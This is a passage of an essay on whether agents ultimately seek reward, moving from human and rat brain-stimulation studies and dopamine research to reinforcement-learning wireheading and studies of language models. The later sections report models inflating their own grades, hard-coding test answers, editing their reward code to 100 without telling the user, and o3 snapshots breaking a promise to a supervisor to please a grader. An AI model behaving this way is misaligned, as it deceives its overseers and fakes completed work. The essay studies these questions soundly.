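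B-19 mostly stimulated his septal region, where Olds and Milner's most persistent rats had their electrodes. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to "Cure" Homosexuality* quotes Heath's figures of 1,200 presses in one three-hour session, and 1,500 and 900 on two other occasions. In the three-hour session, he averaged 400 presses an hour, twice the 200 that Olds had counted as evidence of reward in a rat. He protested whenever anyone took the device away.

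It is less clear how much B-19 enjoyed the stimulation. Heath wrote that B-19 reported pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal, but Berridge and Kringelbach point out that Heath never quoted him as saying anything like "that feels nice". The stimulation made him want more sex and more presses of the button, but it did not bring him to orgasm by itself, and he did not treat it as a substitute for sex. Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that the current produced wanting with little or no liking.

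This goes further than the evidence does. Moan and Heath (1972), in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, list pleasure and euphoria among the states B-19 reported and observers saw, and the lack of an exclamation is a weak reason to dismiss those reports. But Heath was not a reliable witness. Elliot Valenstein, a neuropsychologist and longstanding critic of this research, accused him of working without proper controls and of "reading what he wanted into the data". B-19 probably felt some pleasure, but we can't infer how much from the number of presses.

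A second patient less clearly enjoyed the stimulation. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in the right side of her thalamus, in a nucleus that relays sensation from the body, to treat chronic pain. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) reproduces part of the case report. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic sore on the fingertip she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged for limits on her access to it, then demanded it back soon after.

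When the doctors tested the electrode in the clinic, she described erotic sensations along with anxiety, extreme thirst, and waves of heat and cold, but she did not reach orgasm. Portenoy and colleagues also found that during stimulation the left side of her body became weak and partly numb, her verbal abilities deteriorated, and her stress hormone levels rose.

Incentive salience could explain why someone would keep doing this. Suppose the current makes whatever the patient is attending to more attractive, and she is attending to the dial. Turning the dial then makes the dial more attractive, so she turns it again. This can continue even if turning the dial doesn't feel good and she doesn't expect it to. Heath had noticed something similar in two earlier patients. His paper *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* states that patients will stimulate some regions at high rates for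 reasons other than pleasure. In *Physical Control of the Mind*, the brain-implant pioneer José Delgado describes a man with narcolepsy who had a stimulator for seventeen weeks. The button he pressed most made him feel "good", but he could never reach the end point it seemed to lead to, and he was often impatient and anxious.

This evidence comes from a handful of patients, all of them ill, with electrodes in different places, so it doesn't rule out an electrode that causes intense pleasure. But it does undermine the inference that a rat pressing a lever frantically is in bliss, and much of the rat's reputation depends on that inference. If the current also mainly produced wanting in rats, then the lever gives a rat something different from the pleasure a biologist gets from a clean result.

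### A sudden appetite for salt

An experiment that used no electrodes shows most clearly that wanting can separate from past pleasure. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught twelve rats that when a metal lever slid out of the wall and a sound played, a solution about three times as salty as seawater was about to enter their mouths. The rats found it disgusting. A second lever predicted sugar, and a third predicted nothing. After at least fifty pairings, the rats turned away whenever the salt lever appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

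Then, one night, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that imitate a severe lack of sodium. Laboratory rats get plenty of salt in their food, so none of them had ever been in this state. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without delivering any solution. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went straight to it, then sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as often as on any previous day. Their interest in the sugar lever did not increase, and they continued to ignore the third lever.

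The rats had still not tasted salt in their new state. When the researchers gave them some, the rats showed about forty times as many signs of liking it as before. A few days later, with their sodium back to normal, they partly went back to avoiding the lever, again without tasting the strong solution in between.

A learning program of the simplest kind couldn't do this. Its value function would store a negative number for the salt lever, because everything that had followed the lever was bad, and the number would rise only after the program had tasted the salt and found it good. The rats seem instead to have stored a fact, that this lever means saltiness, and to have worked out what saltiness was worth when they saw the lever again. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had already proposed a formula for this, one version of which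 is

$$\tilde{V}(s_t) = (r_t + \log \kappa) + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

$r_t$ is the value learned in the past, and $\kappa$ represents the current state of the body and brain. If the state is the same as during training, $\kappa$ is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the learned value doesn't change. In an invented example, the learned value of the lever is −2 and nothing else follows it. If a lack of sodium raises $\kappa$ to 50, the lever's value becomes about −2 + 3.9 = 1.9, and the rat approaches. The formula describes this reversal more than it explains it. $\kappa$ probably has to be specific to salt, because a general increase in the value of rewards should have made the sugar lever more attractive too, unless the rats already wanted sugar as much as they could.

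This is hard to reconcile with premise 1 as stated. The rats learned what the lever predicted, but they did not learn to approach it through reward, since all their experience with it had been unpleasant.

A defender can reply that the brain still computes a single reward, with bodily need as one input. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) presents such a model, in which an agent tracks how far its body is from a healthy balance. Metoyer's agents with three internal needs worked in a similar way. The reply is good because the salt result rules out one stored value per cue, but it doesn't rule out one method that recalculates value each time.

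The result is also limited to an inherited appetite and a cue that the rats could walk up to and chew. In earlier experiments, when salt-deprived rats had to choose an action to obtain salt, they generally failed to choose it until they had tasted salt while deprived. Someone deciding whether to apply for a research grant may be more like the rats in those earlier experiments.

### What dopamine signals

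Dopamine is still the most popular candidate for a single reward signal, though the leading theory of what it does makes it an odd thing to seek. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys as they received fruit juice. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. Once a light or sound reliably came before the juice, they fired at the cue instead of at the juice. If no juice followed the cue, their firing dropped when the juice was due.

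*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) identified the dopamine signal as the prediction error from reinforcement learning, which is positive for unexpected juice, zero for fully expected juice and negative when expected juice fails to arrive. On this account, dopamine represents the correction to a forecast rather than the reward itself. Someone who wanted only to maximise this signal should therefore keep their expectations low, and would gain little from predictable rewards such as the company of a reliable friend.

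Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Release Conveys Causal Associations*, challenged the prediction-error theory. They argued that when something important happens, animals look back to learn what tends to come before it, and that dopamine indicates that an event has causes worth learning. In one of their tests, mice received drops of sugar water at random times. The prediction-error account implies that the dopamine response to each drop should stay the same or shrink as the mice get used to the drops, but the response grew.

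Later work has not settled the matter. In *Prospective Contingency Explains Behavior and Dopamine Signals During Associative Learning*, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained mice to associate a smell with water, then added extra water between trials. The dopamine response to the original smell declined if the extra water came without warning, but not if a different smell signaled it. The model of Jeong and colleagues failed to predict this difference, whereas a prediction-error model predicted it once it included a reasonable representation of the time between trials. Burke and colleagues (2026), whose group includes members of the 2022 team, replied with a different kind of evidence in *Duration Between Rewards Controls the Rate of Behavioral and Dopaminergic Learning*. They found that the amount mice learned from each reward increased in proportion to the time between rewards, and that the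 backward-looking model accounts for this. Researchers have so far been able to defend the prediction-error theory by making it more flexible about what the animal represents, which also makes it harder to refute.

For premise 1, the assumption the two theories share matters more than which theory is right. In both, dopamine helps an animal learn how events are connected, but it isn't the reward the animal is learning about. Dopamine isn't the reward in Berridge's alternative either, where it makes cues attractive.

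Dopamine may not be necessary for every kind of motivation. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) found that dopamine neurons responded to the taste of salt differently depending on how much the animal needed it. But blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not change the animals' appetite for salt, although it did affect how much water they drank. This result is also a problem for Berridge, who has long connected dopamine in this area with wanting.

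### Overlap in brain scans

The best evidence for a common reward comes from imaging studies in humans. Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, rises with how pleasant people find a smell, with how pleasant thirsty people find water, and with winning money. In *Processing of Social and Monetary Rewards in the Human Striatum*, Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2008) scanned people while they gambled and while they read what strangers supposedly thought of them. Winning money and reading that strangers thought well of them activated overlapping parts of the striatum, the larger structure that includes the nucleus accumbens. The review *The Experience of Pleasure* (2018) concludes that a single circuit seems to be involved in pleasures as different as food, sex, company and music.

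Overlap of this kind is unsurprising, because people have to choose between things as different as dinner with a friend and an evening's overtime. A brain that makes such choices presumably compares the options on a common scale, which researchers often call a *common currency*. But the scans leave several questions open.

One question is whether the active regions produce the pleasure or only respond to it. Berridge and Kringelbach distinguish between coding a pleasure and causing it, and they think many more regions do the first. In the mid-twentieth century, surgeons damaged the prefrontal cortex of thousands of psychiatric patients. Many of these patients had trouble making decisions or handling their emotions afterwards, but they still enjoyed food and sex. If the orbitofrontal cortex generated those pleasures, the patients should have lost them.

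It is also uncertain what the activity represents. Sambuco and Versace (2026), in *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals*, showed people erotic pictures, pictures of mutilated bodies and photographs of food, some of which predicted a squirt of juice. The nucleus accumbens responded more to the photographs that predicted juice than to the erotic pictures or the pictures of mutilated bodies. This probably doesn't mean that people value juice more than sex. The signal seems to reflect the prospect of an outcome more than how good or exciting the picture is. However, the study is a preprint, and an erotic picture that leads to nothing may be a poor stand-in for sex.

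Scans are also coarse. The smallest unit in an ordinary scan contains hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, so two rewards can activate the same spot through different cells. The same problem arises with bad experiences. Earlier studies had found that being rejected and being burned activate the same regions, but in *Separate Neural Representations for Physical Pain and Social Rejection*, Woo and colleagues (2014) could tell the two apart by the fine pattern of activity inside those regions.

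Even a perfect common currency wouldn't show that there is only one good. A household budget lists rent, insulin and concert tickets in dollars so that the family can decide what it can afford, but the family still buys insulin to treat diabetes. Similarly, a brain could put friendship and food on one scale because it has to choose between them, while the person wants the friend and the food themselves rather than their values on that scale.

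### How much of premise 1 survives

The strong version of premise 1 says that every pursuit depends on one quantity in the brain, and that the rat's electrode raised it. Liking, wanting and learning each fit part of that description. An electrode can raise wanting, but wanting is a pull towards something else, and it would be strange to say that a biologist studies malaria in order to be pulled towards studying malaria. Pleasure is a much more natural thing to seek for itself, but compulsive pressing is poor evidence that the rat felt any. A prediction error is useful to a learner even if nobody would want one.

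A defender of the premise could define the reward signal as whatever finally makes the brain select one action over another. Every pursuit would then depend on the reward signal by definition, including the salt rats' approach to the lever and any act of self-sacrifice, whatever the motive. No counterexample could refute the premise, but it would no longer support the claim that people are after their own reward.

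A more modest version fits the evidence:

People and other animals start and continue pursuits partly because of several brain processes that assign value. Different pursuits share some of these processes, and an electrode can activate some of the processes too.

This is still a substantial claim, because it implies that the biologist's devotion to her work has a mechanism, that the mechanism shares parts with the one behind hunger, and that drugs or disease could damage it. But it gives premise 2 less support, because anyone who says that she ultimately seeks "the reward" has to say which process they mean, and why that process is her aim when the others also keep her working. A reinforcement learning agent, by contrast, does have a single reward, and training shapes its behaviour through that number, so premise 1 is close to true of it by construction.

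## Whether reinforcement learning agents seek reward or what reward trained them to seek

Premise 2 of the indirect-route argument says that whatever keeps an agent pursuing something is what the agent ultimately seeks in it. Reinforcement learning programs are the most favourable place to test this, because researchers can set up a situation in which pursuing the reward and doing the task require different actions, then see which one a program pursues. If premise 2 fails even here, then the fact that a biologist learned her work through reward can't show that she is after reward.

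### An agent that values the reading and one that values the board

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter define two agents with the same beliefs and different ways of choosing. Let $P(s \mid a)$ be the probability, in the agent's view, that action $a$ leads to state $s$ of the world, and $P(r \mid s)$ the probability that it will then observe reward $r$. The *RL agent* takes the action with the highest expected observed reward:

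$$V_{\text{reward}}(a) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid a) \sum_{r} r\, P(r \mid s)$$

The *utility agent*, which follows Hibbard's proposal, has a function $u$ that scores states of the world, and takes the action with the highest expected score:

$$V_{\text{utility}}(a) = \sum_{s} u(s)\, P(s \mid a)$$

Reward does not appear in the second formula, so knowing what its reward sensor would read makes no difference to this agent's choice.

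Their example is a chess program whose referee gives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for anything else. As an invented illustration, suppose the program expects to win 60% of its games and lose the rest, so that playing on is worth 0.2 to either agent. The program could instead leave the game unfinished and rig its sensor to report 1 forever. The RL agent values that at 1 and rigs the sensor, while the utility agent values it at 0, because the game is unfinished, and plays on.

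Somebody has to write $u$ for the utility agent, which is hard if the goal is as vague as making people happy. Everitt and Hutter therefore propose a third design, in which the agent treats reward as evidence about a utility function it doesn't know. This alone wouldn't stop the agent from rigging its sensor, since it would count a rigged reading as evidence that all was well. So they let the agent take an action only if, for any state the action might lead to, the probability of seeing a given reward matches the probability that the state deserves it. A chess program that doesn't know which positions are winning can't be confident that a position deserves a 1, but it can be quite sure that a rigged sensor will show a 1. The mismatch rules out the rigging, so the program instead pursues the positions it currently believes are good.

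Reward shapes everything this third agent learns about its goal, but reward is not the goal. So premise 2 is not true by definition. However, Everitt and Hutter specify their agents' goals, while real programs mostly acquire theirs in training.

### A workshop with a switch

Suppose a robot in a workshop finishes a product on every fifth step and receives a reward of 10 for it. A switch on the wall feeds the reward register directly. It pays 10 on every step the robot presses it, and pressing it makes nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two options are worth

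$$V_{\text{work}} = \frac{0.9^4 \times 10}{1 - 0.9^5} \approx 16.0 \qquad V_{\text{switch}} = \frac{10}{1 - 0.9} = 100$$

The simplest kind of learner stores one number for each option and takes the option with the highest number. If it has worked for a long time and never touched the switch, its stored numbers are 16.0 for work and 0 for the switch, so it keeps working. The switch would give more than six times as much reward, but nothing in the learner represents this.

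Now suppose it bumps into the switch. It corrects its estimates by half of each error, and after each press it is back at the start, where its best option is still work at 16.0. The first press moves the estimate for the switch to

$$0 + 0.5 \times (10 + 0.9 \times 16.0 - 0) \approx 12.2$$

This is less than 16.0, so it goes back to work. It takes a second accident to raise the estimate to

$$12.2 + 0.5 \times (10 + 0.9 \times 16.0 - 12.2) \approx 18.3$$

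From then on, it presses the switch every time. A learner with a 1% chance of trying the switch at each start would need about 200 starts, on average, to reach that point.

A planner, by contrast, predicts what each option would lead to before trying it. If it scores futures by the reward reading it expects, and it understands the wiring, it presses at once. If it scores them by the products made, at 10 each, it does not press, even though it predicts the reading just as accurately.

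| Agent | Value of work | Value of the switch | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner, no presses | 16.0 | 0 | Works |
| Learner, one press | 16.0 | 12.2 | Works |
| Learner, two presses | 16.0 | 18.3 | Presses |
| Planner that scores the reward reading | 16.0 | 100 | Presses |
| Planner that scores products | 16.0 | 0 | Works |

Until somebody installs the switch, all of these agents work, and an observer in the workshop could not tell them apart. Premise 2 is true of the planner that scores readings and false of the planner that scores products.

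Once the learner has taken to pressing the switch, 41 more presses raise its estimate for the switch above 90. If someone then cuts the wire, the learner presses the dead switch 34 times before the estimate drops below 16.0 and the learner returns to work. The planner that scores readings would stop as soon as it found out that the wire had been cut. So even the learner that ended up wireheading presses out of a strong habit that reward trained, and does not aim at reward in the way the planner does.

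### Reward as a chisel

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that most programs trained with reinforcement learning are more like the learner than the planner. He defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. He thinks that few trained agents will be reward optimizers, and that his field has mostly assumed the opposite without much evidence.

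Turner argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" by strengthening the thoughts that led to it. When someone goes out for pizza with friends, takes a bite and enjoys it, their brain makes the thoughts that led to the bite more likely to recur, such as that the shop is nearby or that it will be fun to see everyone. None of these thoughts is about reward. If the person had also been thinking about how strongly the pizza would activate their reward circuitry, that thought would have become stronger too, and they would have moved slightly towards wireheading. On this account, reward reinforces reward-seeking only in an agent that already does some of it.

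Turner applies this to a robot whose trainer presses a button each time the robot puts rubbish in a bin. When the robot works out what the button does, training has strengthened its tendencies towards rubbish and bins, not towards pressing the button. Pressing it would only make the robot more inclined to press it again. A robot that cares about clean rooms even has a reason not to press the button, since doing so would turn it into a robot that no longer cleans. Turner suspects that most people avoid wireheading for the same reason.

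Turner argues that selecting for high reward doesn't necessarily produce agents that want high reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things equally, so the selection doesn't show which of these the agent has learned to seek.

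A more technical objection is that the convergence theorems of reinforcement learning guarantee that certain algorithms end up with the best possible policy for their reward, which in the workshop is to press the switch for ever. Turner answers that these guarantees hold only with far more exploration than any real agent could survive. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, and a sensible agent would avoid exploring wireheading too.

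The workshop example only partly supports Turner. The learner had to try the switch before it could value it, but two tries were enough, and an agent that runs for millions of steps will try such a switch by accident many times. Turner in effect concedes this when he advises keeping the button away from an agent until it can foresee what pressing it would do to the agent.

In a note added in 2023, he limits the claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a program's behaviour directly, without building an explicit model of the world to plan with. He also expects intelligent agents to develop some desire for reward, alongside other, stronger desires.

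### Weak and strong drives to wirehead

Steven Byrnes, who studies how an AI built along the lines of the human brain might behave, asks the same question about agents that do plan. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he divides such an agent into a planner, which acts on a set of desires, and an updater, which edits those desires whenever the reward is higher or lower than they implied. Byrnes says the updater makes whatever the planner happens to be thinking about a bit more or less desirable, without understanding the world or the reward.

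The planner and the updater together form a system that maximises reward, or at least tends to. The planner itself pursues whatever the updater has so far made it desire, which might be food or friendship. Premise 2 sounds more plausible than it should because "the agent" can refer to either the whole system or the planner. The claim that the biologist's brain is organised around reward is about the whole system, while the question of what she seeks is about the planner.

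Byrnes then separates two drives that people tend to run together:

- a *weak wireheading drive* is a desire for more reward, other things being equal;
- a *strong wireheading drive* is a desire for more reward and for nothing else in the universe.

Premise 2 attributes the strong drive to everyone. Byrnes thinks nearly all humans have only the weak one, and he expects planning agents to be similar, because of how the updater works. One reason is timing. If credit goes mostly to whatever the agent was thinking about just before an unexpected reward, the reward itself comes slightly too late to get much credit. Another is what he calls "finders keepers". A child learns that eating candy predicts a certain reward. Years later she learns that some pattern of firing in her brain predicts the same reward. By then candy already predicts it well, so there is no prediction error left, and the updater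 doesn't make her want the neural pattern.

In later writing, Byrnes argues that a strong drive is easy to avoid, because the updater only needs to have credited something other than reward once, but that the weak drive is much harder to get rid of. He uses himself as an example of how someone can know about a reward without wanting it. He has never taken cocaine and is sure that it would produce very intense feelings, yet he is more or less indifferent to the idea of taking it, because his learned values respond to experience and hardly at all to neuroscience papers. In the workshop example, he would know what the switch does, as the planner does, but value it as a learner that has never pressed it would.

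A weak drive may still be enough to make an agent press the switch. Suppose a planner gives products a weight of 1 and the reward reading a weight of $w$. Work raises both, so it is worth $16.0 + 16.0w$. The switch raises only the reading and is worth $100w$. The planner presses if

$$100w > 16.0 + 16.0w, \quad \text{or} \quad w > 0.19$$

An agent that cares about products five times as much as about reward would therefore give up products permanently. If the switch gave a reward of 100 per step instead of 10, a weight of less than 0.02 would be enough. A drive is weak relative to the agent's other desires, but whether the agent acts on it also depends on how much reward is on offer. None of this makes premise 2 true, though, because the planner with a weight of 0.19 does want products and would refuse the switch if it gave only as much reward as work.

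### Why a capable agent might seek reward after all

Turner's most persistent critic, the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that Turner's claim fails even for the algorithms he limits it to. Gwern gives the example of a program that repeatedly chooses between two levers, where only the left lever gives a reward. A simple network with no memory, trained with a policy-gradient method, learns to choose left. If the experimenter then freezes the network and switches the reward to the right lever, the network keeps choosing left indefinitely, as Turner would predict.

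Gwern then has the same method train a network that has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, in an environment where the levers swap from time to time. After training, the experimenter freezes this network too. When the levers swap, it picks the wrong one perhaps five times, gets no reward, and abruptly switches to the other without any retraining. The training method contained no plan or model of the world, but it produced a network that behaves as if it uses both to get reward.

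This result refutes any claim that policy-gradient training can't produce an agent that tracks reward, but it is weaker evidence about what such agents usually seek. The two levers differ only in which one gives reward, so the network could not have learned to prefer something a lever produced. A more informative test would give the network one lever that makes something and another that only raises the reward reading.

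Other participants in the same online discussion pointed to systems that seek reward by design. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, searches through possible moves for those with the highest estimated chance of winning, and winning is its reward. Some developers have a language model write many answers and a separate program, trained to predict human approval, score each one. The user sees only the answer with the highest score. This procedure optimises for the score, but the selection happens outside the language model, which may not itself seek a high score.

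The best-known formal statement of the worry is a 2022 paper by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, whose title states its conclusion, *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites it among earlier work on the problem. In the workshop, the planner that scores readings is such an agent, and the conclusion is clearly right for that planner. It doesn't need to press by accident first, and it will press sooner if it understands the wiring better.

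Intelligence alone doesn't settle the matter, however, because the planner that scores products can be just as intelligent and understand the wiring just as well. Turner makes this point about AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI would wirehead because it is defined to maximise reward, and he doesn't think real training produces agents that approach it. A reason why training should push agents towards scoring readings would help the critics, and Turner's essay contains one. If an agent trains on many unrelated tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, each task strengthens its own narrow skills, while a tendency to work out what earns reward is useful for all of them. He adds that this variety also favours agents that simply do the rewarded activities. Large language models now train on an enormous range of tasks, so they are a good place to look for evidence.

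### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting ran their experiment in November 2025 on two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models judged whether film reviews were positive, did single-digit arithmetic and wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles. In one condition, the reward was an external score for the model's answer. In another, the model also graded its own answer, but the reward was still the external score. In the last, the model's own grade was the reward. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

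Their mathematical prediction was simple. Suppose honest work earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$ per step, which is less than 1, and the model can always award itself 1. Then the best available return from inflating the grade exceeds the best available return from an honest step by at least

$$1 - r_{\text{task}}$$

The result doesn't depend on the discount factor, so patience gives the agent no reason to be honest.

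The models behaved much as predicted. On summaries, where quality is hard to judge, the models' grades exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 out of a possible 1 when the grades controlled the reward and by about 0.55 when they had no effect, so much of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. On film reviews, where the right answer is clear, self-rewarding models inflated their grades by only about 0.20. Llama mostly stopped doing the tasks once it could reward itself. Mistral also inflated its grades but still got 75% of its arithmetic right, which suggests that a model can collect both kinds of reward.

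The data fit two explanations equally well. A model may have discovered that it could have reward for nothing and decided to take it. Or, as in Turner's account, training made high grades more likely whenever the model happened to write one, and after some hundreds of rounds it wrote them habitually, like the learner at the switch. To find out whether the models sought reward, Africa and Ting would have had to change what earned it and see whether the models adapted without retraining, as Gwern's second network did.

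### What Turner says about reward hacking

By 2025, language models were cheating on programming tasks often enough that people asked Turner whether he had been wrong. Typically, a model would write code that returned the exact answers the tests checked for instead of solving the problem. Turner answers that "reward hacking" has covered two things since researchers popularised the term in 2016. In one, the AI satisfies the literal specification in an unintended way. In the other, it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake. He says nearly all observed cases are of the first kind, while his essay was about the second. This distinction resembles the earlier one between gaming and tampering, but Turner's second category is wider because an agent can pursue the reward signal without tampering with it.

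As evidence, Turner cites an Anthropic experiment that tested whether models that had learned milder forms of gaming would go on to edit the code that computed their own reward. Some did, and in one example the model set its reward to a perfect 100 without telling the user. But they did so in well under 1% of trials, even though they had access to the code. Turner thinks his view predicts this low rate, which is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to wirehead. The result is less informative about weak drives, or about models from later and heavier rounds of training.

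Turner has also come to consider reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. In 2022 he thought that agents would acquire other aims before they heard of reward, as children come to love their friends before they learn about dopamine. But language models have read a large part of the internet before their reinforcement learning begins, including many discussions of AI systems that try to maximise reward, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

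The LessWrong essay *Demand characteristics* defends a view closer to his original position. It argues that language models know about reward but are indifferent to it, just as nobody would do something merely because they were told it produces a strong reinforcement signal in the brain. This is plausible for the effect of knowledge alone, but it leaves open whether months of training could turn that knowledge into a motive.

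### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that writes good code because users want it will behave the same as one that writes good code because a grader rewards it, as long as the grader rewards good code. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the most direct test so far, tries to tell them apart by changing what models believe about the grader. The team, from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, trained models on thousands of invented news articles, memos and textbooks that described the preferences of the automated grader and of somebody else. The documents never showed an AI acting on these preferences, so the models couldn't copy the behaviour.

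They began with harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. One copy of a model learned that the grader $G$ prefers feature $f$ while another authority $D$, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. If $R$ is the rate at which a copy shows the feature, the gap in the grader's favour is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

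The experiment needed a second authority because early attempts without one had failed. A model that learned only what the grader liked tended to assume that everyone else liked it too, so it might adopt the style to please the user.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measurement identified the right authority each time. It was less reliable for the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on the other three sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to their training of that version, since the original model already leaned towards the grader.

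They then tested four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken at different points during reinforcement learning and before any safety training. The grader's influence grew as training went on, whichever authority they set against it, though the increase was clear on some sets of tasks and doubtful on others. The balance among users, leadership and a fictional European law changed comparatively little.

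In one test of honesty, the model must promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, then finds that it can't finish the job without it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
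|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it had read any of the documents, the late snapshot already broke the promise close to 87% of the time. So the main effect came from believing in a grader who rewards honesty, which made a mostly dishonest model mostly honest. Of all the evidence, this result comes closest to the biologist in premise 2. The model does the right thing, apparently because it expects that to score well.

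Learning to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained two models that learned to pass programming tests by altering the test files. On one of the style features, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that learned to cheat. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The documents contained nothing about test files, so the cheating models seem to have learned something more general than how to alter them.

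These findings are the best evidence that reinforcement learning can create a motive to please the source of reward, and they count against the view that models are indifferent to it. They have limits, most of which Højmark and colleagues state themselves. The increase over time comes from a single training run, most of the tasks were short, and the extra reading may have changed the models in ways that nobody checked. Asking a model directly would probably be a worse test. When the researchers put the grader's preferences in the prompt instead, one model decided to side with users because the graders would reward that.

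The study also can't show that reward is a model's *ultimate* aim, as premise 2 requires. A model may please its grader because it values approval, or because it wants to avoid modification and keep some other goal intact. Both kinds of model change their behaviour when their beliefs about the grader change, and by design the measurement doesn't distinguish them. "Seeking reward" also has several meanings for a language model. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* separates models that want reward over the whole training episode, models that care only about the return credited to a single action, and models that want developers to select them for use. A model of the last kind might give up reward if that made it more likely to be selected.

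The promise test doesn't meet Turner's definition of a reward optimizer either, because breaking the promise finished the job, so the model didn't have to choose between the task and the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the researchers' shorter account, describes a case that comes closer. A user asked a late snapshot of o3 for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model decided in its reasoning to give an even number and answered 4. Here it did choose reward over the task, but this is a single transcript that the researchers selected as an illustration. Turner's test would require a model to make that kind of choice more than 70% of the time across varied situations, after ordinary training, and to try to influence the reward signal.

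## Whether human desires are for reward or only shaped by it

Premise 2 of the indirect-route argument is that whatever keeps a pursuit going is what a person ultimately seeks in it. Researchers can change what a language model believes about its grader and observe how it behaves, but they can't do the same with a biologist who has spent twenty years on malaria. The debate about humans therefore relies on arguments about what a desire is, on evolutionary theory, and on experiments with rats, monkeys and people. Most of it concerns pleasure, because pleasure is the part of reward that someone might most plausibly want for its own sake. *Psychological hedonism* is the view that people ultimately want nothing except their own pleasure and the absence of pain.

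### Butler's argument

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, gave the classic argument against this view in his *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726). He held that appetites are for external things, and that getting those things could not please anyone without a "prior suitableness between the object and the passion". Food pleases a hungry man because he wants food. If he wanted only pleasure, nothing he obtained could please him. So someone who feels pleasure must already want something other than pleasure. The biologist is delighted when her compound kills the parasite because she already cared whether it did.

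The standard objection, which the philosopher Elliott Sober developed in a 1992 paper on Butler, is that Butler's argument shows only that the desire for food comes before the pleasure of eating, not where that desire came from. A hedonist can say that the man wants pleasure, believes that eating will bring it, and wants food for that reason. He then eats and is pleased, as Butler describes. People can be pleased to get something even when they want it only as a means to something else. Someone who wants a train ticket solely to visit her sister may still be pleased to get the last one.

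Some pleasures also come without any earlier desire, such as the smell of lilac from a garden that a walker didn't know was there. Butler was probably right that many pleasures depend on wanting something other than pleasure. To refute hedonism, though, he needed to show that people want some of those things for their own sake.

### Two ways for pleasure to govern desire

Justin Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, argues that the old idea that pleasure and pain control us covers two different claims. An *instrumental desire* is one that a person has only because they believe satisfying it will help satisfy another desire. An *ultimate desire* would remain even if the person stopped believing that satisfying it helped with anything else. People can have several ultimate desires, which may conflict, and an instrumental desire can become ultimate over time.

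*Inferential hedonism* is the claim that people have ultimate desires only about their own pleasure and pain. On this view, they want a warm meal or a friend's recovery because they have inferred that it will please them. *Reinforcement hedonism* is the claim that ultimate desires can be about anything, but that each one persists only because the person associates it with pleasure, even if they have no belief about that association.

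If reinforcement hedonism is true, the biologist may ultimately want fewer people to die of malaria. She would have stopped wanting this if it had never brought her pleasure, but pleasure is not what she wants. Premise 2 would turn reinforcement hedonism into inferential hedonism. Garson accepts reinforcement hedonism but rejects inferential hedonism. His position resembles Turner's claim that reward shapes what an artificial agent seeks without becoming its goal.

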